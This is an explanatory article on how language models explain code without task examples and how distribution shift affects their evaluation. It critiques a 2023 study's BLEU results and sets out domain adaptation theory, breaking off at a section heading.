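# Zero-shot code explanation under distribution shift, and how to evaluate models on unfamiliar codebases

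## What code-explanation models do and how they are adapted

Code explanation is the task of describing in plain language what a piece of code does. When the description is only about a sentence long, researchers usually call the task code summarisation. Programmers have long written these descriptions by hand, as comments in the code or as separate documentation, but the descriptions have lagged behind changes to the code. Attempts to automate the work go back more than a decade. Most current systems are language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and code and then produce new text a fragment at a time.

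Here is a small function in the programming language Python.

```python
import time

def recent(events, days):
    cutoff = time.time() - days * 86400
    return [e for e in events if e["at"] >= cutoff]
```

One explanation of it takes ten words:

> Returns events no older than the given number of days.

Another takes about eighty:

> This function filters a list of events by age. It calculates a cutoff by subtracting the requested number of days, at 86,400 seconds each, from the current time in seconds. It then builds a new list of every event whose "at" value is at least the cutoff, including events dated in the future, and leaves the original list unchanged. An event without an "at" value causes an error, and an empty input list produces an empty list.

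A short summary and a detailed explanation of the same code can both be correct. A programmer skimming a file of fifty functions wants the summary, while someone trying to find out why an event vanished from a report wants the detailed explanation. The code alone doesn't determine which is needed. Researchers often score a model by comparing its output with one existing reference explanation, so a model that writes ten words where the reference has eighty can score badly even if those ten words are accurate.

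Most people who want code explained are programmers working with code that someone else wrote. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), a review of 29 studies, lists maintenance, code review and the training of new team members among the uses. In a survey by Anthropic (2025) of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, 42% reported using Claude every day to understand existing code. Only debugging, at 55%, was a more common daily use. The company's security team used Claude on unfamiliar code. Anthropic sells Claude, so these figures may be well above the norm.

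Coding agents now need explanations too. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can open files, run commands and edit code. *Meta-RAG on Large Codebases Using Code Summarization* (2025) describes a system that stores a summary of each code file, so that agents looking for a bug can search the summaries first. An agent may need an explanation complete enough to work from, and Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Remember Your Trace*. They delete the body of a function, give a model the documentation and the function's opening line, and check whether the model can rewrite the function. The eighty-word explanation above would probably pass, but the ten-word one would probably fail because it omits the "at" value.

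### What each method tells the model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Pretraining is the first and broadest round of training, on very large amounts of text and code. In *CodeT5*, for example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) hid 15% of the tokens (the fragments of words and symbols that a model processes) in about 8.35 million pieces of code and trained their model to restore them. Roughly 3.16 million of the pieces came with a natural-language description, and they then trained the model to produce the description from the code and the code from the description. So a pretrained model may have been trained on a great many explanations of code before any user asks it for one.

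What happens after pretraining fits into a formula that Farjana and colleagues use:

$$S = f_\theta(P(C; A))$$

A code-explanation model *f*, with weights *θ*, takes a prompt and returns an explanation *S*. A template *P* forms the prompt by joining the code *C* with any other content *A*. To adapt the model to a task, one changes either the weights *θ* or the added content *A*.

Fine-tuning changes *θ* by training the pretrained model further on pairs of code and explanation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the usual number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. A low-rank adapter reduces this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. For example, a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows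 and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter adds to it the product of two thin tables, *U* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *V* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the model computes with *W + UV*. Training changes only *U* and *V*, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The adapter learns from the same pairs as full fine-tuning but has less capacity to store what it learns.

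Few-shot prompting, also known as in-context learning, leaves *θ* unchanged and puts worked examples into *A*, each a piece of code with its explanation, before the code to be explained. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit. In zero-shot use, *A* holds only an instruction, such as a request to summarise the code that follows.

The methods differ greatly in how much they tell the model about the kind of explanation someone wants. Thousands of training pairs convey the usual length, tone and vocabulary, and whether to mention error cases, without explicit instructions. They also convey incidental patterns in the dataset. Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that fine-tuned models may rely on such patterns and generalise poorly outside their training data. A handful of examples in a prompt conveys the same information less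 precisely. Farjana and colleagues cite studies in which few-shot summaries came closer to a project's own style when the examples matched the domain.

A zero-shot model's only information about the task is the instruction. Brown and colleagues conceded that this can be unfair even to a person. For example, someone asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would not know what to put in the columns. Similarly, "Explain this function" doesn't specify whether the explanation should be ten words or eighty. The user can partly fix this by asking for one sentence aimed at a newcomer, which gives information about the task just as an example would. Unwritten conventions are harder to put into an instruction, and Farjana and colleagues report that zero-shot summaries often lack detail and miss a project's own terms.

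"Zero-shot" here means that the model gets no worked examples and no extra training for the task at hand. The task may still be familiar, because most chat models have been further trained on instructions and answers, which may well include requests to explain code. Brown and colleagues point out that earlier writers sometimes applied the term to any method that left the model's weights unchanged, even with examples in the prompt.

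### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or adapt a model and the data used to test it. The code may differ, for example by using unfamiliar libraries or another programming language. What people count as a good explanation may also differ, even when the code is much the same.

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as a training set and out-of-distribution if they do not, so both terms depend on which training set is meant. Suppose the function above comes from a company's private billing system. It is out-of-distribution relative to a fine-tuning set of open-source Python functions, but in-distribution relative to ten few-shot examples from the same billing system. Its status relative to the pretraining data is less clear. Those data presumably never included this exact function, but public code contains many functions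 that filter a list by date.

A zero-shot model has a pretraining distribution but no task-specific one, because it receives no example explanations for the task. So when a study finds that zero-shot prompting does better "when training and test data differ", the training data are the ones the competing methods used. The result could mean that the zero-shot model handles unfamiliar code well, or that mismatched examples hurt the other methods' performance.

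A zero-shot model can still face distribution shift when the code it explains differs from its pretraining data. Developers of the leading models seldom publish that data in full, so outsiders can rarely measure the shift.

### From single functions to whole repositories

CodeT5 shows how researchers approached the task in 2021. Wang and colleagues built it in two sizes, with 60 million and 220 million weights, and capped its input at 512 tokens, enough for a function but not for a project. They fine-tuned it to summarise single functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection in six programming languages. They tested it on other functions from the same collection, so the test was, by design, in-distribution relative to the fine-tuning set.

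General-purpose models have since taken over much of this work. Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agent4cs*, report that an early study found ChatGPT worse at summarising code than fine-tuned models, while later studies of stronger models found that prompting worked better on most benchmarks. Radosky and Polasek (2026), in *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling*, reviewed 57 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that zero-shot prompting was popular and few-shot prompting less so. The older approach of using models without a prompt, as is often done with CodeT5, was still common in those papers.

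The units of code being explained have also grown. A function often makes sense only alongside the functions it calls, which may sit in other files of the same repository, the folder tree that holds a project's code. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) reports that research still focuses largely on single functions and snippets, but that newer systems are moving to whole repositories. According to *CodeWiki* (2025), systems that paste the entire repository into one prompt did worse on larger codebases, and Tang and colleagues note that industrial codebases often far exceed 300,000 tokens.

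Newer systems document a repository in parts. Agent4cs, built by Tang and colleagues, summarises individual code files and then works upwards folder by folder. One agent writes the summaries, a second extracts keywords from the folders below, and a third requests revisions. The system runs on off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5. Bae and colleagues use a single agent that documents each part of a repository after the parts it depends on, and checks each new text against what it has already written. A run typically takes more than a thousand steps. They added this check because earlier systems contradicted themselves. In those systems' output, a language model acting as judge found conflicts in an average of 13% of the pairs of documents that described connected code.

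In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it weighted the sample to offset familiarity with its products. Explanation is seldom the whole purpose of a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classed 14% of about 400,000 sessions with the agent Claude Code as planning or exploring, which includes working out how an existing system behaves. But an agent that fixes a bug also has to work out what the code does, even if no one asks for a written explanation.

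Agents also fit the term "zero-shot" only loosely. Their weights stay fixed and nobody picks worked examples for them, but they open files that contain the project's own comments and documentation. In terms of the formula, an agent fills in *A* as it works, partly with samples of the style that a zero-shot model is supposed to lack. Zero-shot scores for a bare model given one function and for an agent with access to the whole repository therefore measure different things.

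Bhattacharya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring Large Language Models for Code Explanation* that zero-shot prompting beat few-shot prompting and fine-tuning when the training and test sets differed. Many already believed that prompting in general holds up better than fine-tuning under distribution shift, but *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) criticized earlier comparisons for using models of different sizes. If the zero-shot advantage is real, how far an evaluator can rely on it depends on its cause. If the competing models had unsuitable examples, the advantage will shrink once someone supplies better ones. If the model saw the test code during pretraining, the advantage will not carry over to a private codebase. If it comes from broad pretraining that lets the model handle unfamiliar code, it should last, at least for code that resembles something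 in the pretraining data.

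## The 2023 study that found zero-shot prompting ahead

Bhattacharya and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch compared five openly available language models on 100 short pieces of Python code, each with a reference explanation. They ran every model zero-shot and again with ten worked examples in the prompt, and they fine-tuned one of the five.

The 2023 study's results only partly support the advantage it reported for zero-shot prompting under distribution shift. Most of the top scores came from zero-shot runs, but worked examples helped some models and hurt others, and the one model the team fine-tuned improved. The training and test sets differed mainly in the length of their explanations, and BLEU, the study's main metric, normally penalises short answers heavily.

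### Two datasets with different kinds of explanation

The 100 test pairs come from IRSE, a competition at a 2023 conference on information retrieval. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite the organisers' overview, *Generative AI for Software Metadata* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2023), but it describes a different dataset, 9,048 comments on C code that competitors had to classify as useful or not useful. The pairs probably belong to a second task, for which *Call For Participation* (Dave, 2023) invited teams to summarise Python code. Neither document identifies who wrote the reference explanations. One of them begins "This code snippet uses the re (regular expression) module in Python" and then goes through two lines of code step by step. It reads like a chatbot's answer, and a language model may have written it.

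The worked examples and the fine-tuning data came from CoNaLa, a dataset that Yin, Deng and colleagues built from Stack Overflow in *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (2018). Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CoNaLa, presents it as a test for systems that write code from a description, the reverse of code explanation. Annotators turned question titles into commands, so that "how do I merge dictionaries" became "merge dictionaries". They then added details from the code, such as variable names, changing as little else as possible. A CoNaLa description therefore states what a programmer wanted to do without explaining how the code does it.

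Some of the descriptions are also wrong. Bhattacharya and colleagues print this one as a typical pair:

```python
re.sub('[^A-Z]', '', s)
```

The description is "remove uppercased characters in string 's'". In fact the code removes everything except the capital letters A to Z.

Bhattacharya and colleagues report that explanations average 84.28 words in the test set and 14.68 in CoNaLa. The test explanations are nearly six times as long, while the test code is only about one and a half times as long (21.18 tokens against 13.92). The mismatch is mainly a convention shift, a change in what counts as a good explanation. The code in the two datasets is similar, and the paper's sample snippets from each call the same function, `re.sub`.

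For few-shot prompting, the team picked ten CoNaLa pairs at random. For fine-tuning, they trained CodeUp-13B, a code model with 13 billion weights, on 1,666 CoNaLa pairs. They used QLoRA, which trains a low-rank adapter while storing the original weights in compressed form. Each training example included an instruction to write a one-line summary.

### The results, model by model

The study reports two kinds of score. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of words in the model's explanation that appear in the reference, with a deduction if the explanation is shorter than the reference. BLEU-2 and BLEU-N also count longer matching runs of words.

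The other score uses CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and natural language, to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. If *e*ₘ is the vector for the model's explanation and *e*₉ the vector for the reference, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e_m \cdot e_g}{\lVert e_m \rVert \, \lVert e_g \rVert}$$

Two texts whose vectors point the same way score 1. The formula does not explicitly penalize short texts, although length may still affect the vectors. The score is useful mainly for comparisons, because a similarity of 0.5 does not mean that half of an explanation is correct.

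| Model | BLEU-1, zero-shot | BLEU-1, few-shot | Similarity, zero-shot | Similarity, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.338 | 0.424 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Instruct | 0.189 | 0.164 | 0.498 | 0.483 |
| CodeUp-13B | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.310 | 0.416 |
| StarCoder-15.5B | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| Llama-2-Coder-7B | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.475 | 0.342 |

Worked examples lowered BLEU-1 for CodeLlama, StarCoder and Llama-2-Coder, and raised it for Llama-2-70B and CodeUp. Similarity fell for only two models, CodeLlama (by just 0.015) and Llama-2-Coder. On BLEU-N, CodeLlama did slightly better with examples (0.044) than without (0.036).

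Much of the apparent harm from adding examples to the prompt comes from one model, Llama-2-Coder. Averaged over all five models, BLEU-1 falls from 0.095 without examples to 0.066 with them. Without Llama-2-Coder, the average rises from 0.072 to 0.077. Average similarity across all five models is slightly higher with examples, at 0.402 compared with 0.391.

The evidence against fine-tuning is weaker still. CodeUp is the only model the team tried all three ways, and its zero-shot scores were the lowest of the three on every measure they reported. Fine-tuning raised its BLEU-1 from 0.010 to 0.047 and its similarity from 0.310 to 0.429. Zero-shot prompting beats fine-tuning in this study only when different models are compared, such as zero-shot CodeLlama with fine-tuned CodeUp. But CodeUp had the lowest zero-shot scores of the five models, so its low score after fine-tuning may only mean that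 it was a poor model to begin with.

Part of CodeUp's gain might come from a change of prompt. Its zero-shot prompt asked for about ten words, while the fine-tuning instruction asked for one line with no word count. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not specify which wording they used to test the fine-tuned model.

The smaller differences in the table may also be noise. The test set has only 100 items, and the team gives no margins of error. They also don't report repeating the few-shot runs with another random set of examples, which could easily change a difference as small as CodeLlama's.

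### Why a short answer scores so low

BLEU began as a metric for machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, in the model's text and the reference. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here *pₙ* is the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word that occurs once in the reference can count as a match only once, so a model can't raise its score by repeating it. The weights *wₙ* are normally equal and add up to 1. For BLEU-1, which counts only single words, the formula reduces to BP × *p*₁.

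BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a model could score perfectly by writing one word that is almost sure to be in the reference, such as "the". If the model's text has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model copies the typical length of a CoNaLa description and writes 15 words, while the reference has 84. The brevity penalty is then exp(1 − 84/15) = exp(−4.6), or about 0.01. Even if the answer is accurate and every word in it occurs in the reference, its BLEU-1 can't exceed this value.

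A mismatch in the other direction lowers the score much less. An 84-word explanation scored against a 15-word reference incurs no brevity penalty. At most 15 of its 84 words can match, so its BLEU-1 can reach 0.18, about 18 times the maximum when the lengths are reversed. The study happened to pair short examples with long references, the combination that BLEU penalizes most.

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the few-shot losses to length: the models saw short explanations from CoNaLa and so produced short ones for the test code. The scores fit this account. With examples, StarCoder scored 0.020 on BLEU-1 and Llama-2-Coder 0.023, about what a good explanation of 17 or 18 words would get against an 84-word reference. Without a brevity penalty, a score of 0.02 would mean that only one word in fifty matched the reference. Even an irrelevant English sentence would usually score higher, because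 it would share words like "the" and "of" with the reference. Many of the outputs were therefore probably short, though some may have been empty or garbled.

Length is still only a probable cause, because the team reports neither how long the outputs were nor which implementation of BLEU they used. The implementation matters a great deal, since Shi and colleagues found that six variants from earlier work on code summarisation gave rather different scores to the same summaries. Some software packages had bugs that could produce scores above 700%, although the maximum should be 100%. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe BLEU as giving more weight to shorter n-grams, whereas NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit, weights them equally by default.

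It is also unclear whether they computed BLEU once over the whole test set or separately for each explanation. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) notes that BLEU was designed for whole collections of text and that scores for single sentences are less reliable. The choice also affects the brevity penalty, since an average of separate scores can depend heavily on a few long outputs.

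The explanation based on description length doesn't extend to fine-tuning, because training on CoNaLa's short descriptions improved CodeUp's scores. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that "similar arguments" apply to fine-tuning because that data also came from CoNaLa, but there was no drop in scores to explain.

### The zero-shot prompts also set a length

The team used two zero-shot prompts, following the models' documentation. They asked Llama-2-70B, CodeLlama and CodeUp for a one-line summary with an average of 10 words. They asked StarCoder and Llama-2-Coder to describe the purpose of the code in simple English, with no limit on length.

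A ten-word answer scored against an 84-word reference has a brevity penalty of about 0.0006. A model that followed the ten-word instruction exactly would therefore score close to zero, however accurate its answer, while one that ignored it could score far higher.

This may explain why examples helped some models and hurt others. Llama-2-70B and CodeUp, which had instructions to write about 10 words, scored higher on BLEU-1 after seeing examples that averaged 15 words. StarCoder and Llama-2-Coder had no length limit, and the same examples may have led them to write less.

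CodeLlama fits less well, because it received the ten-word instruction but scored 0.189 zero-shot. If the team computed standard BLEU over the whole test set, its outputs must have averaged at least 32 words, because the brevity penalty alone would push the score for shorter outputs below 0.189. CodeLlama therefore probably ignored the limit. By the same calculation, Llama-2-70B must have averaged at least 22 words with examples in its prompt, so it did not just copy the examples' length.

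The prompts also cast doubt on the study's other main finding, that code models explain code better than a general-purpose model. Llama-2-70B was the largest of the five models and the only general-purpose one. Its low zero-shot BLEU-1 score might only mean that it kept closer to the ten-word limit than CodeLlama did. With examples in the prompt, it ranked second of the five on both BLEU-1 and similarity.

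### The 2024 follow-up

Two members of the team, Bhattacharya and Gupta, soon ran a similar comparison without the mismatch. In *Selective Shot Learning for Code Explanation* (2024), they took their examples from CoNaLa's training set and tested the models on 350 other CoNaLa items. They tried ten random examples and several ways of picking ten to suit the code being explained. The reference explanations in both sets average about 14 words.

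The study's proposed method uses a separate language model to label items in each snippet, such as libraries, functions and classes. For each type of item, it divides the number of items two snippets share by the number of distinct items across both, then adds up the results. The ten snippets with the highest totals become the examples. The method ignores variable names, values and data types. For `os.mkdir(path)`, which creates a folder, it would tend to pick other snippets that use the `os` library.

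| Model | BLEU, zero-shot | BLEU, ten random examples | BLEU, ten selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Coder-7B | 0.292 | 0.364 | 0.408 |
| CodeUp-13B | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.412 |
| StarCoder-15B | 0.291 | 0.373 | 0.435 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.399 |

Few-shot prompting outperformed zero-shot prompting for every model, even with random examples. It also did better for all four models in each of five categories of Java functions from another dataset, TLC. The examples and test items there again came from the same source.

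Both studies tested StarCoder and Llama-2-Coder with the same zero-shot prompt and with a few-shot prompt containing ten random CoNaLa pairs. In the 2023 study, the examples cut StarCoder's BLEU-1 from 0.069 to 0.020 and Llama-2-Coder's from 0.189 to 0.023. In the 2024 study, they raised both models' BLEU scores by more than 0.07. The biggest known difference between the studies is the test set, which suggests that examples help when they resemble the reference explanations and can hurt when they don't.

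The two studies aren't perfectly comparable. Bhattacharya and Gupta capped outputs at 32 tokens in 2024, and there is no record of such a cap in the 2023 study. The cap probably helped zero-shot prompting by cutting off long answers that would have matched CoNaLa's short references badly, but few-shot prompting still did better. The studies may also have used different versions of BLEU, so it is safer to compare the direction of each change than its size.

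For StarCoder, random examples account for more than half of the total gain, 0.082 out of 0.144. Since these examples have no particular connection to the code the model must explain, they probably help mostly by showing the form of a CoNaLa description, a short command that names the variables.

Better-chosen examples can also change the content of an explanation. One test item opens a file for writing and then closes it. When the examples came from an older method that matches snippets by shared words, CodeLlama explained the code as creating a new file. With examples from the new method, it described the code as erasing the file's contents, matching the reference explanation. In Python, opening a file this way creates it if it doesn't exist and empties it if it does, so each explanation is right in one case. A higher BLEU score here partly reflects choosing the same case as the reference.

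Bhattacharya and Gupta did no fine-tuning, so their study leaves that half of the 2023 claim where it was.

### Missing comparisons

The 2023 study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that someone who has only unsuitable examples may do better to leave them out. On these 100 pairs, adding ten examples with much shorter explanations than the references sharply lowered the BLEU-1 of two models, and a model given no examples had the best BLEU-1 and similarity scores. The study's closing section makes a similarly narrow claim, that zero-shot prompting works well when there aren't enough examples for prompting or fine-tuning.

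The team fine-tuned only one model, which improved, so the study doesn't show that zero-shot prompting beats fine-tuning. It also gives almost no evidence about unfamiliar code, since both datasets consist of short Python snippets.

A few more runs would have tested the length explanation. The team could have kept the same ten CoNaLa snippets and rewritten their explanations to about 84 words. If few-shot prompting had then scored higher than zero-shot, the style of the original explanations would have caused the losses, since the code in the examples would not have changed. The team could also have asked every model for about 84 words in the zero-shot prompt and reported the output lengths.

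Few-shot examples from the same source as the test set would have been a natural control. Dave advertised more than 40,000 pairs of Python code and descriptions for training, but Bhattacharya and colleagues do not mention using them. Those descriptions may not have been as long as the test references. If they were, a prompt with ten of the pairs would have shown whether few-shot prompting fails in general on this test or only with examples from CoNaLa.

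The most useful additional fine-tuning experiment would have been to train CodeLlama and Llama-2-Coder on the same CoNaLa pairs, because their zero-shot scores were high enough for a drop to show. A drop would have directly supported the claim that zero-shot prompting beats fine-tuning under a mismatch, at least for a mismatch in length. Training the same models on long explanations would then have shown whether the drop came from fine-tuning itself or from the choice of data.

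Testing the claim for unfamiliar code would require a different experiment, one that keeps the length and style of the explanations the same but changes the code, for example to a private library that none of the models has seen. Zero-shot prompting would count as more robust if a model's scores fell less with it than with fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

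## The different things that can shift between training and test

The training and test data in the 2023 study differed mainly in the length of their explanations, about 15 words versus 84. When a company tries a model on its private code, the code itself is new to the model. The theory of distribution shift treats these as separate changes.

Let *x* be a piece of code and *y* an explanation of it. The probability of finding a particular pair in a dataset is the product of two parts:

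$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

*P(x)* describes which code appears in the dataset and how often, and *P(y | x)* describes which explanations people write for a given piece of code. For example, one dataset might nearly always pair the `recent` function from the first section with a ten-word summary, while another pairs it with an eighty-word account.

An input shift is a change in *P(x)*, and a convention shift is a change in *P(y | x)*. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard names, which are covariate shift for an input shift alone and concept shift for a convention shift alone. Both shifts can also happen together, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues then considered "impossible to solve". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) calls this combination full shift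 and uses "label shift" for concept shift.

According to Hupkes and colleagues, covariate shift is the easiest of these to handle without more training. Under concept shift, it isn't clear what a model should do, because the training and test data pair the same input with different outputs. For example, a model trained on ten-word summaries has learned its task correctly if it keeps writing ten-word summaries, even if the test references are eighty words long.

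An input shift alone can make the references longer on average, even when the convention hasn't changed, because longer functions usually need longer explanations. In the 2023 study, however, the explanations differed in length far more than the code did, so most of the difference must come from the convention.

### Shifts in the code

Researchers have studied at least seven kinds of input shift in code.

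| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Project | The training code runs a web server and the test code plays video. |
| Organisation | The training code comes from one bank and the test code from a rival. |
| Author | The training authors write long loops and the test author prefers one-line expressions. |
| Time | The test code calls a library function that did not exist when the training code was written. |
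| Token frequency | The test code is full of matrix operations that seldom occur in the training code. |
| Syntax structure | The training functions are flat lists of steps and the test functions nest conditions inside loops. |
| Programming language | The training code is in Python and the test code is in R. |

Many published scores involve little shift between training and test data. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (2021) found that 15 of 18 earlier papers on code summarisation shuffled functions from many projects together before dividing them into training and test sets, so functions from one project could appear in both. Four papers kept projects apart, and none trained models on older code and tested them on newer code.

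In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) used file paths to group JavaScript functions by organisation, project and folder. Their source, CodeSearchNet, did not split any project between the training and test portions, but one organisation could own projects in both, so they removed those overlaps.

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could identify which problem a short program solved. Many of the programs were contest entries. For the author shift, they reserved all the entries of some programmers for testing, and for the time shift, they reserved the newest entries. For token frequency, they looked for programs containing tokens that were rare elsewhere. For syntax, they compared syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest, and reserved the programs whose trees differed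 most from the rest. Each program's right answer stayed the same, so these are close to pure covariate shifts.

Researchers can also create a shift by rewriting the test code without changing what it does. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for several datasets in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, so each original test item has an altered version. This pairing rules out that the shifted programs are harder problems, which remains possible when researchers sort existing programs into groups.

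A shift can be measured separately for code and text, rather than summarised as a single distance. *GenCodeSearchNet* (Diera, Dahou and colleagues, 2023) did this by comparing the tokens in several test sets with those in a training set of about 250,000 Python functions and their descriptions. It used total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets use every token equally often and 1 when they have no tokens in common.

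| Test set | Distance in code | Distance in text |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions with names replaced | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Java functions | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Python functions paired with web search queries | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| R scripts by researchers | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Measured by token counts, replacing the names in Python code moves it almost as far from the training set as switching to Java, but a programmer who knew only Python would find the Java less familiar. Token counts are therefore a crude guide to how unfamiliar code is, and more elaborate detectors can fail too. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested methods for flagging out-of-distribution code on syntax changes that cut a classifier's accuracy by up to 15.69 percentage points. Every method scored below 59%, where guessing would score 50%.

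### Shifts in the explanation

Hu and colleagues' categories have no counterpart for explanations, but the `recent` function can illustrate four ways a convention may differ.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | The training explanation has ten words and the test explanation has eighty. |
| Purpose | The training explanation tells a caller what the function returns and the test explanation helps a maintainer find out why an event is missing. |
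| Audience | The training explanation is for Python programmers and the test explanation is for an accountant who wants to know which events count as recent. |
| House style | The training explanation is a single command, "Return recent events", and the test explanation lists arguments, return value and errors under fixed headings. |

Diera and colleagues' search queries are an example of a change of purpose. A function's description records what the code does, while a query expresses what someone wants code to do. The queries are much further from the training text than the descriptions of the renamed functions are (a distance of 0.53 against 0.13). However, this distance measures a change in *P(y)*, the overall mix of texts, which can also change because the code has changed. The code did change here, since the functions paired with queries averaged about 56 tokens, against 167 in the training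 set, so this is a full shift.

In practice, code and convention probably change together most of the time, because a new project usually has its own house style. Diera and colleagues note that their R scripts differ in commenting habits as well as syntax, and *Context Matters* (2026), a study of code summarisation in 12 Python projects, cautions that its findings may not apply to languages with other documentation conventions. A lower score on a new project or language therefore doesn't show which change caused it.

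### A limit on the error after a shift

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on the error of a classifier that answers yes or no. In code explanation, such a classifier could decide whether the explanation of a given function should mention its error cases.

In their theory, a domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that assigns the right answer to each input. The classifier learns from a source domain *S*, and its users apply it in a target domain *T*. For every classifier *h* in the class *H* of classifiers that the learner can choose from,

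$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The target error *ε*ₜ(*h*) is the probability that *h* gives the wrong answer on code from the target distribution. The source error *ε*ₛ(*h*) is the same probability on code from the source distribution, and ordinary training is meant to reduce it.

The divergence *d* compares the two distributions of code, *D*ₛ and *D*ₜ. Any two classifiers in *H* have a rate of disagreement on source code and a rate of disagreement on target code. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. If two classifiers agree on all the source code but disagree on 30% of the target code, we can't tell from source data which of them is right, and the divergence term adds at least 0.3 to the limit. If the two distributions are identical, the term is zero.

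The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in *H* can achieve across both domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$$

The proof compares *h* with this best joint classifier, *h*\*. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target distribution. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source distribution by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source distribution is at most *ε*ₛ(*h*) + *ε*ₛ(*h*\*). Adding these together gives the limit, because the source and target errors of *h*\* sum to *λ*.

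A convention shift enters through *λ*. Suppose both domains contain exactly the same code but follow different rules, *f*ₛ and *f*ₜ, about mentioning error cases. The divergence is zero. Wherever the rules disagree, any classifier must be wrong by one of them, so for every *h*

$$\Pr[f_S(x) \ne f_T(x)] \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)$$

and *λ* can't be smaller than the rate at which the rules disagree. If they disagree about 40% of functions, *λ* is at least 0.4, and a classifier that has learned the source rule perfectly will be wrong on 40% of the target code. Another million functions with source-style explanations would not help, however closely the code resembled the target code.

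Examples that follow the target convention do help. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training that gives target examples a weight *α* and source examples the weight 1 − *α*. The error that such training minimises differs from the target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda\right)$$

which shrinks to zero as *α* approaches 1. The drawback is that a learner who relies on a handful of target examples may fit their accidents.

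The divergence can be estimated from code alone, but *λ* can't. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the joint error usually takes at least some labelled target data, so someone has to read explanations from the new codebase to find out whether its conventions differ. Even without a convention shift, *λ* may be high because *H* contains no classifier good enough for either domain. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that *λ* is zero when both domains follow the same rule and *H* contains it.

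Adding an instruction to the input is another way to avoid the problem. Hupkes and colleagues cite the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Adding the product type to the input removes the contradiction. Similarly, specifying one sentence or a full account in the prompt makes the desired convention part of *x*, so a single model can satisfy both. This turns a concept shift into a covariate shift, or into no shift at all if the training data included similar instructions.

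The limit applies to generated text only by analogy. Its proof relies on a yes-or-no error that behaves like a distance, and Ben-David and colleagues note that other measures of error lead to other forms of the limit. BLEU, for example, does not behave like a distance because it is not symmetric. It penalises a short text scored against a long reference far more than the reverse.

The same code can also have many acceptable explanations. If the writers in both domains mention error cases half the time at random, every classifier has an expected error of 0.5 in each domain. Then *λ* is 1 and the limit is useless, even though nothing has shifted. The version of the theorem that estimates divergence from samples also adds a term that grows with the flexibility of *H*. For a model with billions of weights, this term would normally exceed 1, the highest error possible. The reasoning about conflicting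 rules still applies to text, since no single output can match two incompatible conventions.

### Four hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to datasets that researchers built for the purpose, but harder to apply to real codebases. Unless stated otherwise, the fine-tuning set in each case below is a collection of public Python functions with one-sentence descriptions.

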